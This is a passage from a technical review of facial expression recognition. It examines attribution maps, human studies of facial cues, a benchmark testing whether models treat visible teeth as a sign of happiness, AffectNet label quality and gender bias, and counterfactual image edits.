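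Among the single regions, the mouth gave the highest accuracy for neutral, happy and angry faces, while the eyes led to the least confusion for surprise in most cases. In the covering test, however, the eyes and eyebrows determined the label of the angry face. The two findings on anger are compatible, because a network given the whole face may not rely on the mouth even if the mouth is informative on its own.

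### Computing an attribution map

The simplest attribution maps apply to networks with an uncomplicated final step. Such a network has a set of feature maps, small grids whose values show how strongly some learned pattern is present at each position. Let fₖ(x, y) be the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and let wₖ be the weight that the network has learned to give that map for "happy". The score for "happy" is

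S = Σₖ wₖ Σₓ,ᵧ fₖ(x, y)

Changing the order of the sums shows how much each position contributes:

M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x, y)

Enlarging M to the size of the photograph gives a class activation map, the type that Lian and colleagues used.

Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, extends this idea to networks with a more complicated final step. It runs the photograph through the network and keeps the feature maps. For each value in them, it calculates the gradient, which is how much the "happy" score would change if that value rose slightly. Each map's weight is its average gradient. Grad-CAM adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero. In the simple network above, the gradient at every position in feature map k is wₖ, so Grad-CAM produces the class activation map with its negative values set to zero.

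That last step matters for a smile with angry eyes. Suppose one feature map detects smiles and has a weight of 2 for "happy", while another detects frowns and has a weight of −3. If the smile map has a value of 4 at the mouth and the frown map has a value of 2 at the brow, the mouth contributes 8 to the score and the brow contributes −6, reducing the score to 2. But Grad-CAM replaces −6 with zero, so its map highlights only the mouth, as if the eyes had no effect. To find out whether a frown affects the network's output, researchers need to keep the negative values or compute a separate map for "angry".

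Lian and colleagues' class activation maps highlighted the mouth most strongly in happy faces in all three image sets. The eyes and mouth were both prominent for fear and surprise, and several regions contributed to anger and disgust. The researchers describe these as the areas that concern humans in emotion recognition, but the maps measure only a network. They also come from a second, less accurate type of network, so they do not explain the accuracies in the table.

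### Heat maps and Ekman's descriptions

*Unveiling the Human-like Similarities of Automatic Facial Expression Recognition* (Gaya-Morey, Ramis-Guarinos and colleagues, 2024) compared attribution maps from 12 networks. Nine were general image networks, including AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. The other three had only a few layers and were built for facial expressions. Eight of the general networks had learned to classify objects from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, before training on faces. The faces came from five collections of mostly posed expressions (CK+, BU-4DFE, JAFFE, WSEFEP and FEGA).

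They used LIME, a perturbation method, which needs only a classifier's outputs for altered pictures. A program divided each face into about 30 patches of similar pixels. LIME then blacked out different combinations of patches to make 1,000 versions of the picture, recorded the classifier's score for each version and fitted a simple equation to the results:

score ≈ b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₃₀z₃₀

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is black, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the estimated importance of the patch. Because LIME hides several patches at once, it can detect cues that substitute for one another. In the earlier example, some versions would hide both the smile and the raised cheeks, so LIME would assign some importance to each. The blacked-out faces are still unlike those the network was trained on.

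The researchers stretched each map so that the eyes, nose and mouth always fell in the same place, and averaged 500 maps for each network and expression. They compared the results with masks based on Ekman and Friesen's descriptions of expressions as sets of action units. The mask for happiness, for example, marks the areas involved in raising the cheeks and pulling up the lip corners. Their main measure of agreement was intersection over union:

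IoU = area marked on both the map and the mask ÷ area marked on either

An intersection over union (IoU) of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap. The average IoU across all networks and expressions was 0.25, ranging from 0.21 for AlexNet to 0.31 for InceptionV3. Disgust had the highest average, at 0.42, while happiness had 0.19 and fear had 0.18. The researchers also report an average F1 score of 0.38, but this is not separate evidence, because F1 for any one map equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU).

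Gaya-Morey and colleagues conclude that the networks recognise expressions differently from people. But their masks show which parts of a face move, not where people look or which parts they use. A viewer may recognise fear from the eyes alone even though the brows, lips and jaw also move, and a map of the regions that viewer used would overlap only partly with the mask. The masks also don't support the researchers' suggestion that networks focus on smaller regions than humans do.

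The scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Two unrelated regions that each cover 30% of a picture would have an IoU of about 0.18 on average, so an IoU of 0.25 could be close to chance or well above it, depending on the sizes of the regions. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean that a network uses different features than people do. The networks with the best match for happiness highlighted only the mouth, which the researchers consider humanlike. None of them reached 0.29, because the mask also includes expression lines around the nose.

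Comparisons between the networks do not depend on the masks and are more informative. The eight pre-trained networks gave weight to the mouth for every expression, and it stood out in almost all of their 48 maps. The four networks trained only on faces had more scattered maps. The pre-trained networks were also deeper, so either pre-training or depth could explain the difference. All the networks except ResNet50 were between 80% and 84% accurate, so networks that use different parts of the face can be similarly accurate.

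Every expression in Gaya-Morey and colleagues' list includes at least one movement of the lips or jaw, such as tightened lips for anger and a dropped jaw for surprise. A network that uses the mouth for all six expressions may therefore be responding to real differences between them, although the researchers regard the constant emphasis on the mouth as a departure from Ekman's descriptions. The emphasis would be a problem if it led the network to give too little weight to the eyes when they indicate a different emotion from the mouth, and the maps don't show whether it did.

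### What people use when they see only part of a face

Direct measurements of people are a better standard than the masks. In *Transmitting and Decoding Facial Expressions*, Smith, Cottrell and colleagues (2005) made these measurements with Bubbles, a method Gosselin and Schyns introduced in 2001. Bubbles reverses the covering test by hiding most of the face and revealing small, random parts. In *Transmission of Facial Expressions of Emotion Co-Evolved with Their Efficient Decoding*, Schyns, Petro and Smith (2009) added results from three more viewers to the 2005 data, for a total of 17.

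On each trial, a computer chose one of 70 photographs, which showed ten people with six emotional expressions and a neutral one. It split the picture into layers, from fine details such as wrinkles to the coarse pattern of light and dark. It then revealed soft-edged spots at random positions in five of the layers, put the layers back together and asked the viewer to choose one of seven labels. The program added or removed spots so that viewers were correct 75% of the time for every expression. For each point in each layer, the researchers calculated

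share correct = correct trials in which the point was visible ÷ all trials in which it was visible

A point that makes no difference has a share of about 75%, and informative points have higher shares. The informative points were in the smiling mouth and the eyes for happiness, and in the wide-open eyes for fear.

The researchers also ran a program that stored all 70 photographs and chose the one that best matched the visible parts, as a benchmark for the information in the pictures. Compared with this program, people relied more on the corners of the mouth to recognise happiness and less on the forehead to recognise fear. Hermann and colleagues proposed a similar measure of shortcut bias for networks, which subtracts an optimal classifier's reliance on a feature from the network's. People also over-rely on the smile by that standard, but the program was limited to 70 pictures. Schyns and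 colleagues suggest that people may favour such features because they are more informative across the much larger range of faces seen in daily life.

Wegrzyn, Vogt and colleagues (2017), in *Mapping the emotional face*, used a slower method with 94 students. A grid of 48 white tiles covered each face, and one randomly chosen tile disappeared every second. Students stopped the sequence as soon as they recognised the expression, then chose one of seven labels. For each correct answer, the visible tiles received a weight:

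weight = 1 − number of tiles removed ÷ maximum number

Tiles that were often visible when students answered quickly and correctly received high totals. The mouth was the most useful region for recognising happiness and disgust, and the eyes for fear, anger and sadness. Students sometimes recognised an expression, especially happiness, from only one or two tiles.

All the photographs, including the neutral ones, had open mouths, so students could not identify a happy face just by seeing that its mouth was open. They had to notice the shape of the mouth or how much of the teeth it showed. However, the experiment used only 14 photographs of two people, showed each photograph 16 times and told students after every answer whether they were right. They could have learned to recognize particular photographs from particular tiles. The viewers in the Bubbles experiments could have learned in a similar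 way, since they saw parts of the same 70 photographs thousands of times.

The table compares the regions that people used with those highlighted in the average LIME maps of the 12 networks.

| Expression | People (Bubbles) | People (tiles) | Twelve networks (LIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Mouth and eyes | Mouth | Mouth |
| Disgusted | Mouth and wrinkles around the nose | Mouth | Nose and mouth |
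| Surprised | Open mouth | Eyes and mouth | Eyes and area around the mouth |
| Fearful | Wide-open eyes | Eyes | Mouth and chin, sometimes the eyes |
| Angry | Eyes and corners of the nose | Eyes | Most of the face, especially the mouth |
| Sad | Eyebrows and corners of the mouth | Eyes, especially the brows | Mouth, nose and the area between |

People and networks both use the mouth to recognise happiness, so a highlighted mouth on a happy face is poor evidence that a classifier works differently from a person. They differ more clearly on fear, anger and sadness, for which people rely more on the eyes and networks more on the lower face. The small network that Minaee and Abdolrashidi tested fits this pattern for fear but not for anger. The studies used different photographs and methods, so the table is only tentative evidence of where people and machines differ.

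### What a highlighted mouth leaves open

A classifier could produce the same heat map for an ordinary happy face whether it responds to bright teeth, to upturned lip corners, or to a smile combined with relaxed brows. Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *SketchXplain* that a user of these maps may know which region to look at without understanding why it is relevant.

Some evidence suggests that networks can learn more than brightness. According to Gaya-Morey and colleagues, Khorrami and colleagues found that the patterns that most strongly activated filters inside an expression network corresponded to action units. However, a filter that responds to a smile may be responding partly to the exposed teeth.

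In *Visual Saliency Maps Can Apply to Facial Expression Recognition*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested how much a classifier can learn from the layout of eye-catching regions alone. They replaced each face with a map that predicted where people would look, then trained a network to label the expression from that map. It labelled 50% of the images in one FER2013 test set correctly, compared with 73% for a network trained on the faces themselves. On CK+, the figures were 63% and 89%. Happiness and surprise were the easiest expressions to distinguish.

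These scores are well above the one in seven expected from random guessing, so the position and spread of eye-catching regions carry information about the expression. But the maps came from a deep network trained on records of human gaze, rather than from a calculation of contrast and orientation like the Itti and Koch algorithm. The network may have learned to mark mouths and eyes because people look at them, and people may look at them partly because of their meaning. The experiment also does not show that a classifier given the whole face uses this layout.

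Newer classifiers are more accurate than the networks in these region studies. *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems* (Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat, 2026) reports that a model called POSTER++ labelled 92% of RAF-DB images correctly. The whole-face network of 2019 reached 83%. POSTER++ probably uses more than the mouth, since the mouth-only network of 2019 reached 60% on that set, although a modern network trained on mouths might do better. When Jamróz and colleagues tested the RAF-DB version of POSTER++ on another set, ExpW, its accuracy fell to 52%. A shortcut could cause such a drop, but the researchers emphasise another possible cause, differences in how the two sets were labelled. We can't tell from these accuracy figures whether newer classifiers still give the mouth as much weight as the older pre-trained networks did.

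More detailed maps do not necessarily solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues' system first predicts facial movements, such as raised brows or a dropped jaw, and then uses them to predict the expression. It produces a Grad-CAM map for each movement instead of a single map for "happy". But its training penalises highlighted pixels that are far from where the movement should appear. A map that highlights the lips for a lip movement is therefore partly a result of that penalty, and the system could still be detecting the movement from the brightness of the teeth.

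Applying the Bubbles method's layers to a classifier could help show which features of the mouth it uses. A network that needs only the coarse layers may be using a broad bright patch, while one that needs the fine layers may be using the edges of the lips or the gaps between teeth. Neither result would fully separate the effect of the teeth from that of the smile, because a smile also changes the coarse pattern of light and dark. To separate them, researchers need to compare smiles with and without visible teeth, either in a benchmark annotated for teeth or by editing only the teeth in each image.

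## Benchmarks sorted by whether teeth are visible

Tsangko, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Smiles*, recorded whether teeth are visible in 3,500 web photographs from AffectNet, a very large collection of labelled faces. This makes it simple to compare smiles with and without teeth. Their set contains 500 images for each of seven labels: anger, fear, disgust, happiness, neutral, sadness and surprise. A single annotator marked each image as "teeth visible" or "teeth not visible", with no category for partly visible teeth.

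The researchers asked ten vision-language models to choose one of the seven labels for each face. For comparison, they ran ViT-FER, a classifier trained specifically on facial expressions. They scored each model by its unweighted average recall (UAR), the share of each label's faces that the model got right, averaged over the seven labels. Random guessing gives a UAR of about .14. Over all 3,500 images, ViT-FER scored .44 and the vision-language models ranged from .10 to .53, with three of the ten beating ViT-FER.

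Nearly all the models did worse on faces without visible teeth. The best one fell from .56 to .45, and ViT-FER fell from .46 to .39. Chance is unlikely to explain these two drops, because with this many images the sampling error in the difference between faces with and without visible teeth is about two percentage points. SmolVLM, a small model, scored slightly below ViT-FER on faces with teeth and above it on faces without.

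Tsangko and colleagues conclude that the models use visible teeth as a shortcut for identifying happiness. In the abstract of the version published in *IEEE Access* in November 2025, they call teeth a "salient but non-causal" cue. "Non-causal" is a strong word here, because a broad smile exposes the teeth, and visible teeth can make a smile look more pleasant.

### What teeth alone can predict

The annotator's counts show how closely teeth go with each label:

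| Label | Teeth visible | Teeth not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 378 | 122 |
| Fear | 329 | 171 |
| Disgust | 309 | 191 |
| Surprise | 274 | 226 |
| Anger | 196 | 304 |
| Sadness | 146 | 354 |
| Neutral | 112 | 388 |

Happy faces show teeth most often, at a ratio of about 3.1 with visible teeth to 1 without (the paper's text gives 3.4 to 1). But most fearful, disgusted and surprised faces show teeth too, and only 22% of the 1,744 faces with visible teeth are labelled happy.

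The best rule that uses only whether teeth are visible picks the most common label in each column, "happiness" if they are and "neutral" if they aren't. It is right on 378 + 388 = 766 of the 3,500 images, or 21.9%, compared with 14.3% by chance. The best vision-language model was right on 52.6%, so it must have used much more than the presence of teeth.

That rule's UAR also wouldn't drop. Among faces with visible teeth, it always predicts "happiness", so it gets every happy face right and every other face wrong, for a UAR of 1/7. Among faces without visible teeth, it always predicts "neutral", and its UAR is again 1/7. A classifier that depends entirely on teeth would therefore pass the test that ViT-FER and the best model failed.

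For a model that uses teeth along with other cues, UAR could rise or fall, because relying on teeth helps with toothy happy faces but hurts with toothy fearful and disgusted ones. A more direct measure is how often a model classifies a face as happy when the label is something else, compared with and without visible teeth. In the notation of the two-by-two table, this difference is y₁₀ − y₀₀, the effect of a conspicuous mouth on faces that are not pleasant. UAR does not capture this effect because it counts a fearful face classified as happy the same as one classified as surprised.

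### Are the toothy faces simply easier?

The two groups of photographs may differ in more than whether teeth are visible. If the faces with visible teeth show stronger expressions on average, as in the posed Karolinska photographs of anger, a model that ignored teeth would still classify them more accurately.

People might find them easier too. Tsangko and colleagues did not ask anyone to label the same images, so we can't tell whether the models' drop of 7 or 11 points is larger than a human viewer's would be.

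AffectNet provides a rough human standard for the whole set, but not separately for faces with and without visible teeth. For *AffectNet*, Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) had two people label 36,000 of the photographs independently, and the two chose the same category 60.7% of the time. Agreement was 80% for happy faces, 61% for fearful ones and 51% for neutral ones. It averages about 65% over the seven labels in the teeth benchmark, or about 73% excluding answers of "contempt", "none", "uncertain" or "non-face", which the annotators could also choose. The best model's 53% is well below both averages, but human agreement could also differ between faces with and without visible teeth.

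*AffectNet+* (2024) sorts AffectNet images into easy, challenging and difficult by comparing automatically computed emotion scores with the annotator's label. If the programs that compute those scores rely on teeth, closed-lip smiles will tend to land in the difficult group, and comparing faces of equal difficulty will hide the effect of visible teeth. Matching faces on human ratings of intensity, or using pictures in which only the teeth differ, would avoid that problem.

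### Reports of teeth that are not there

The most striking result in *Reading Smiles* concerns only the best model. This model appears as GPT-4o in the text but as GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in the model list and results table. It received a longer prompt than the others. Besides choosing an emotion, it had to report whether teeth were visible, describe the lips, eyes, eyebrows and forehead, and score valence and arousal.

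Its reports on teeth matched the annotator's 69% of the time. The table gives its success at naming the emotion in three situations:

| Teeth in the photograph | Model's report | Accuracy | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | .659 | .475 |
| Not visible | Not visible | .501 | .420 |
| Not visible | Visible | .614 | .329 |

In the last row, where the model reported teeth that the annotator had marked as absent, it labeled the vast majority of faces "happiness", including every surprised face. Tsangko and colleagues conclude that wrongly detecting teeth makes the model more likely to choose "happiness".

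But accuracy in this group was 61%, higher than when the model correctly reported hidden teeth. If nearly all of its answers were "happiness" and 61% of them were right, most of these faces must have been labelled happy. The model identified these closed-lip smiles correctly but got the teeth wrong. The low UAR comes from the other six labels, which make up six-sevenths of the average however few faces have them. The set has only 122 happy faces without visible teeth, so if those account for nearly all the correct answers, the group contains at most about 200 images. Some labels may then have only a handful of faces each.

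The emotion label could also influence the teeth label. A model that has already labeled a face happy may then label teeth as visible because happy faces usually show them. The prompt makes this more likely because its sample answer gives the emotion first and the teeth second. Each part of a language model's answer depends on the parts before it, so if the model kept to the sample's order, its teeth label depended partly on the emotion label it had already produced.

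The top row is also hard to reconcile with the idea that noticing teeth helps. The model's UAR was .56 on all faces with visible teeth but only .475 on those where it reported them. If both figures come from the same answers, the model must have recognised at least some emotions better when it overlooked the teeth. A close link between "teeth" and "happiness" in its answers would explain this, since a frightened face it reported as showing teeth would often be one it had also called happy. That link is evidence of an association inside the model, but these figures can't show whether perceiving teeth leads the model to answer "happiness" or answering "happiness" leads it to report teeth.

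### The model's own list of features

Tsangko and colleagues next tested how well the reported features predict the model's valence scores. They fitted a linear regression with a weight for each feature:

valence ≈ constant + .64 (eyebrows raised) + .39 (eyebrows relaxed) + .30 (lips slightly open) + .28 (teeth mentioned in reasoning) + .23 (lips fully open) + .08 (teeth visible) − .20 (mouth open) − .39 (forehead wrinkled)

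The features explained 72% of the variance in valence and 77% in arousal. Eye openness had almost no weight for valence. For arousal, visible teeth had a weight of .16 and wide-open eyes had a weight of .25.

The eightfold difference between the eyebrow and teeth weights for valence probably overstates how much more eyebrows matter. The regression splits the mouth into five heavily overlapping features, so the teeth weight of .08 is the effect of visible teeth when the lips, the mouth and the mention of teeth stay the same, which rarely happens. The weights of the two teeth features add up to .36. The eyebrow weights are probably measured relative to furrowed brows, and raised brows score only .25 higher than relaxed ones.

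It is odd that raised eyebrows are the best sign of pleasantness, because they are typical of surprise and fear, while happiness is usually described as raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners. One possible explanation is the prompt, whose sample answer describes a happy face with fully visible teeth, an open mouth, wide-open eyes and raised eyebrows, with a valence of 0.85 and an arousal of 0.75. A model that imitates the sample would report raised eyebrows and visible teeth whenever it answered "happiness", whatever the photograph showed. Repeating the test with no sample, or with one in which a sad face has raised eyebrows, would show how much of the pattern the prompt created.

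A larger problem is that both sides of the regression come from the same written reply. An R² of .72 shows that the model's scores fit its descriptions, but not that the described features determined the scores. The researchers' other check has the same limitation. They trained a second program to predict the model's emotion label from its valence and arousal scores alone, and it was right 78% of the time. That could result from the model scoring valence carefully or from it generating a number to match the label it had just written.

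Other work gives reason to doubt such self-descriptions. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, built a system that estimates which action units are present and then predicts from those estimates, so they could set one unit to zero and see whether the prediction changed. On faces of people in pain, they compared the units that drove the predictions with those in a standard formula for pain. Agreement was only 0.08 after ordinary training but rose to 0.57 when training rewarded the system for responding to the right units. When the attached language model wrote freely, its explanation did not track the units behind the prediction. The system was purpose-built, but a general model like GPT-4o has no built-in mechanism that would make its stated reasons more reliable.

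### Newer models and better questions

The models in *Reading Smiles* are no longer current. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), which concerns the emotions that pictures evoke in viewers, was already testing GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro by March 2026. The two most relevant newer benchmarks of facial expression do not sort their faces by whether teeth are visible.

*Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark FERBench, which tests 20 models on 11,072 photographs from four collections, including AffectNet. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the AffectNet images, with 50.5% correct. GPT-4o scored 12.7% and GPT-5 scored 13.3%, about what random guessing would achieve with eight labels. Both tended to answer "neutral". Over the four collections, GPT-4o recognised only 1.4% of the happy faces, so any link it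 makes between teeth and happiness had almost no effect on its answers here.

FERBench attributes the neutral answers to blurry images. That explanation is doubtful for AffectNet, whose original faces average 425 pixels across. The wording of the prompt may matter more, since *Reading Smiles* told the GPT model that it must always answer and make its best guess. A model with the same name ranked at the top of one benchmark and at the bottom of the other, on faces from the same collection.

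The second benchmark shows how much the prompt can affect a model's score. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with an earlier prompt that demanded exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.432 on the same portraits with another prompt that did not.

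Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven open models one question at a time, such as whether the face expresses anger, and recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes". On the five emotions that the experts agreed on most, the models' average agreement with an expert rose from 0.425 with written answers to 0.553 with this method. Agreement between two experts was 0.468. The gain was small and inconsistent on real photographs of posed expressions.

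A model's written label changes only when a different emotion becomes the most likely, so a model could score faces with visible teeth much higher on happiness and still label them all "fear". The probability that it answers "yes" to "Does this face express happiness?" could reveal that shift. Asking about teeth in a separate conversation would also keep the answer to one question from influencing the other.

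### Where models could learn the link

AffectNet shows how web photographs can link visible teeth with happiness. Mollahosseini and colleagues collected over a million faces by entering 1,250 phrases in six languages, such as "joyful girl" and "furious young lady", into three search engines. They excluded popular stock-photo sites, partly because the poses looked unnatural. Twelve trained annotators then labelled about 450,000 of the images.

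The searches returned happy faces whatever the researchers searched for. In the table, the second and third columns show the share of search results that annotators assigned each label. The last column is an estimate that assumes teeth are visible as often among all the faces with a given label as among the 500 in the teeth benchmark.

| Emotion searched for | Results showing that emotion | Results showing happiness | Faces with this label in AffectNet | Estimated number with teeth |
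|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 48.9% | 48.9% | 146,198 | 110,500 |
| Sadness | 15.7% | 27.2% | 29,487 | 8,600 |
| Anger | 12.2% | 29.5% | 28,130 | 11,000 |
| Surprise | 16.0% | 30.4% | 16,288 | 8,900 |
| Fear | 4.0% | 28.6% | 8,191 | 5,400 |
| Disgust | 2.7% | 33.0% | 5,264 | 3,300 |
| No separate search (neutral) | – | – | 80,276 | 18,000 |

A search for frightened people returned seven times as many happy faces as frightened ones. Mollahosseini and colleagues think this is because people prefer to publish pictures of themselves looking positive.

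The imbalance makes visible teeth a much stronger sign of happiness in the full collection than in the benchmark. By these estimates, about 67% of the faces with visible teeth in AffectNet are labelled happy, compared with 22% in the benchmark, where every label has 500 images. The teeth-only rule would be right about 55% of the time. A classifier trained on the full collection without any correction for the imbalance could therefore improve its accuracy there by treating teeth as evidence of happiness. Doing the same on a set with as many fearful faces as happy ones would lead to errors.

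This is a plausible origin for the link, but nobody has traced it in the models that Tsangko and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's training images are secret, and the researchers could not rule out that AffectNet was in some models' training data. A model trained on photographs from the web was probably trained on the same excess of smiles.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The annotators are a second possible source. Only one person labelled each photograph in the teeth benchmark, as with every photograph outside the double-labelled group, so some of a model's apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

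Kim and Wallraven (2021), in *Label quality in AffectNet*, asked 13 people to relabel 800 of the photographs, 100 for each of eight labels. Of their 10,400 votes, 83% differed from the original label. The votes shifted toward "neutral" and "happy", and people relabelled many of the contemptuous faces as one or the other. The researchers had picked faces that looked confusing, so the figure is weak evidence about AffectNet as a whole. But when a model classifies a difficult face as happy and the original label is different, a group of human viewers may also choose "happy". Kim and Wallraven did not separate the faces by whether teeth were visible.

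People agreed much more closely on valence than on labels or arousal. One person's valence ratings correlated with another's at .87 on average, compared with .55 for their patterns of labels and .47 for arousal. A benchmark that compared models with several people's valence ratings would therefore have a more reliable standard than one person's label.

AffectNet's own valence scores are less suitable because they are not independent of the labels. The annotation program warned annotators when their valence score fell outside a preset range for the emotion they had chosen. For happy faces, any score that was not positive triggered the warning. Annotators could ignore it, and *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild* (2026) notes many images whose valence and label still conflict. But the warning discouraged annotators from recording the case of interest here, a face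 they would call happy but find unpleasant.

### Different labels for the same movements

Annotators may also have systematic biases, which more labels per image would not remove. Chen and Joo (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, tested for one by asking whether women and men receive the same label when their faces make the same movements. They used action unit 6 (raised cheeks) and action unit 12 (pulled-up lip corners), which together define a happy expression. On their definition, the labels are unbiased if

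P("happy" | units 6 and 12, man) = P("happy" | units 6 and 12, woman)

for every combination of the two units. This condition separates biased labels from an unbalanced collection. If women simply smile more in web photographs, more of them will be labelled happy, but a woman and a man with the same smile should still have the same chance of that label.

A program called OpenFace detected the action units. Chen and Joo first compared it with expert coding of 24,600 photographs and found it equally accurate for both sexes, at about 86% for unit 6 and 89% for unit 12. They then examined several collections. The table gives the percentage of faces labelled happy.

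| Collection | Both units present: men | Both units present: women | Only unit 12: men | Only unit 12: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, labelled by people | 77.8 | 86.0 | 60.8 | 72.5 |
| AffectNet, labelled by a network | 90.7 | 93.4 | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| ExpW | 80.1 | 87.0 | 66.3 | 77.0 |
| RAF-DB | 80.8 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 86.8 |
| Chicago Face Database | 88.4 | 89.0 | 38.3 | 48.7 |

All the differences in the first four rows, which come from web photographs, are statistically significant. Men with the same action units were also more likely than women to be labelled angry. The second row, which covers AffectNet images labelled by a network trained on the human labels, shows the same kind of difference.

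Chen and Joo found no significant difference in the Chicago Face Database or the Karolinska photographs, which both contain laboratory poses. They suggest that experts check such collections more carefully. For faces with only unit 12, however, the gap in the Chicago photographs is 10 points, nearly as large as AffectNet's. The gap is not significant because the collection has only 1,207 images, so the evidence that laboratory labels are free of bias is weak.

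Teeth could contribute to these gaps. Action units 6 and 12 do not specify whether the lips are parted, so two smiles with the same units can show different amounts of teeth. If women in web photographs show their teeth more often than men when they smile, annotators may be responding partly to the teeth rather than to the person's sex. The same method could test this by replacing "man" and "woman" in the equation with "teeth hidden" and "teeth visible", provided that OpenFace is first shown to detect closed smiles as accurately as open ones. If annotators favoured smiles with visible teeth at equal action units, a model that did the same would be reproducing their judgement.

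Models inherit this kind of bias. Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW and tested it on Chicago photographs in which the same share of women and men, 36.3%, were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. They then randomly changed some training labels until men and women with the same action units were equally likely to be labelled happy. A network trained on the revised data labelled 36.6% of the women and 36.0% of the men happy, reducing the gap from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5. *Probing Bias in Facial Expression AI*, a later study from the University of Jena, also found that recent classifiers respond more strongly with "happy" to women's faces.

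Chen and Joo object to changing labels, because it amounts to training on falsified data, so they developed a correction that leaves the labels alone. It compares photographs in threes. Photographs i and j show the same action units, photograph k shows different ones, and f is the network's internal description of a photograph, a list of numbers. Training adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, ‖f(i) − f(j)‖² − ‖f(i) − f(k)‖² + α)

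The double bars stand for the distance between two descriptions. The penalty is zero only when i is closer to j than to k by at least the margin α. The network therefore learns to give similar descriptions to faces with the same movements, even if their labels differ.

Over five training runs, the correction reduced the average gap from 5.9 percentage points to 0.6, while the best of four existing methods reduced it to 2.9. With a smaller network and less training data, the gap fell from 7.9 points to 2.8. The 0.6-point average had a spread of 2.0 points across runs, so the correction does not reliably remove the gap. The gap does not measure accuracy, since a classifier that called every face happy would have a gap of zero.

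This correction could backfire for smiles. Chen and Joo define similarity for happiness by action units 6 and 12 alone, and a smile with angry eyes can contain both. Training would then pull the description of that face toward that of a genuinely happy one, because the definition leaves out the lowered brow. Including unit 4, which lowers the brow, would prevent this. Adding pairs of smiles that have the same action units but differ in how visible the teeth are would make the method correct for teeth as well.

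## Image edits and retraining as causal tests

Photographs with and without visible teeth also differ in who they show, how they are lit and, often, how strong the expression is. Researchers can avoid most of these differences by comparing a photograph with a copy in which a program has changed one attribute, for example by adding a smile. They call the edited copy a counterfactual, meaning a picture of how the person would have looked with that change.

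### Making and checking an edited face

In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) made such edits with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. They used 64-by-64-pixel images from CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels such as "smiling" and "mouth open". To edit a photograph, the program runs the process backwards with the photograph's own labels, which yields a noise pattern that would regenerate it. A second network condenses the face into a list of numbers that helps preserve the person's identity. The program then switches the label from "not smiling" to "smiling" and removes the noise again. Because the noise pattern and the list of numbers stay the same, most of the picture should as well.

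Diffusion models tend to ignore their labels, so the program can exaggerate the influence of the new label at every step:

noise to remove = e₀ + ω (e₁ − e₀)

Here e₁ is the model's estimate of the noise given the new label and the list of numbers, and e₀ is its estimate without them. A guidance scale ω of 2 doubles the difference between the two. Stronger guidance produces the smile more reliably but alters more of the face. Rasal and colleagues checked the smiles with a separate classifier. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false smiles, rose from 92.3 without guidance to 94.9 at ω = 2 and 95.7 at ω = 3. The measured visual difference between the edited face and a copy redrawn with its original labels also rose, from 0.050 to 0.066 and then 0.077.

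The program also alters a face slightly when the labels stay the same. The average pixel error of these unchanged copies was 0.007 without guidance and 0.130 at ω = 2. A classifier's score could therefore shift just because the program has redrawn the picture. A fairer comparison uses two redrawn versions of each face *i*, where s is the classifier's score for "happy":

dᵢ = s(face i redrawn with the change) − s(face i redrawn without it)

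The average of these differences estimates the effect of the edit. To test whether chance could explain that average, researchers can assume that the edit does nothing, so each difference is as likely to be negative as positive. They then flip the signs at random many times and count how often the new average is at least as far from zero as the original. If the score rose for all ten faces, only 2 of the 1,024 possible sign patterns would give an average that far from zero, a p value of about 0.002.

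Editing a photograph comes closer to a causal test than sorting photographs does. A classifier with fixed settings receives two pictures that differ only by the edit, so the edit must have caused any change in the score. But the edit may have changed more than intended. In early trials by Rasal and colleagues, smile edits sometimes removed the person's hair or glasses, because the program had learned accidental links between these attributes and smiling. The researchers reduced the problem by also giving the program labels for sex, lipstick, baldness and hats, and keeping those fixed. Less noticeable side effects, such as brighter skin, could also change a classifier's score.

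### Why the smile edits cannot isolate the open mouth

Rasal and colleagues assume that smiling causes the mouth to open, and whenever they switched "smiling" on or off, they switched "mouth open" to match. This follows the statistics of CelebA-HQ and suits their purpose, which was to produce convincing edits rather than to find out what a classifier uses. A test of saliency, however, needs to separate the two properties. In the two-by-two table, the edit goes straight from a closed, unsmiling mouth to an open smile, so the shift in the score combines both effects. A smile with the mouth closed would help to separate them.

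The assumption is also only partly true of faces. In the benchmark by Tsangko and colleagues, 122 of the 500 happy faces showed no teeth. The program takes "smiling" and "mouth open" as separate inputs, so researchers could request a smile with a closed mouth. They would then have to check the result, because the F1 scores cover only smiling and glasses. The smile check is itself done by a classifier, and if that classifier responds to teeth, it will accept an edit that adds teeth without much of a smile. Human raters would be a better check, preferably on larger images, since teeth fill very few pixels in a picture 64 pixels wide.

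### Searching for the change that flips the label

Rasal and colleagues chose an attribute and changed it. Delzer and Bender instead chose the answer they wanted from the classifier and used a program to search for a small, realistic change to the image that would produce it. This approach can uncover a cue that nobody thought to test.

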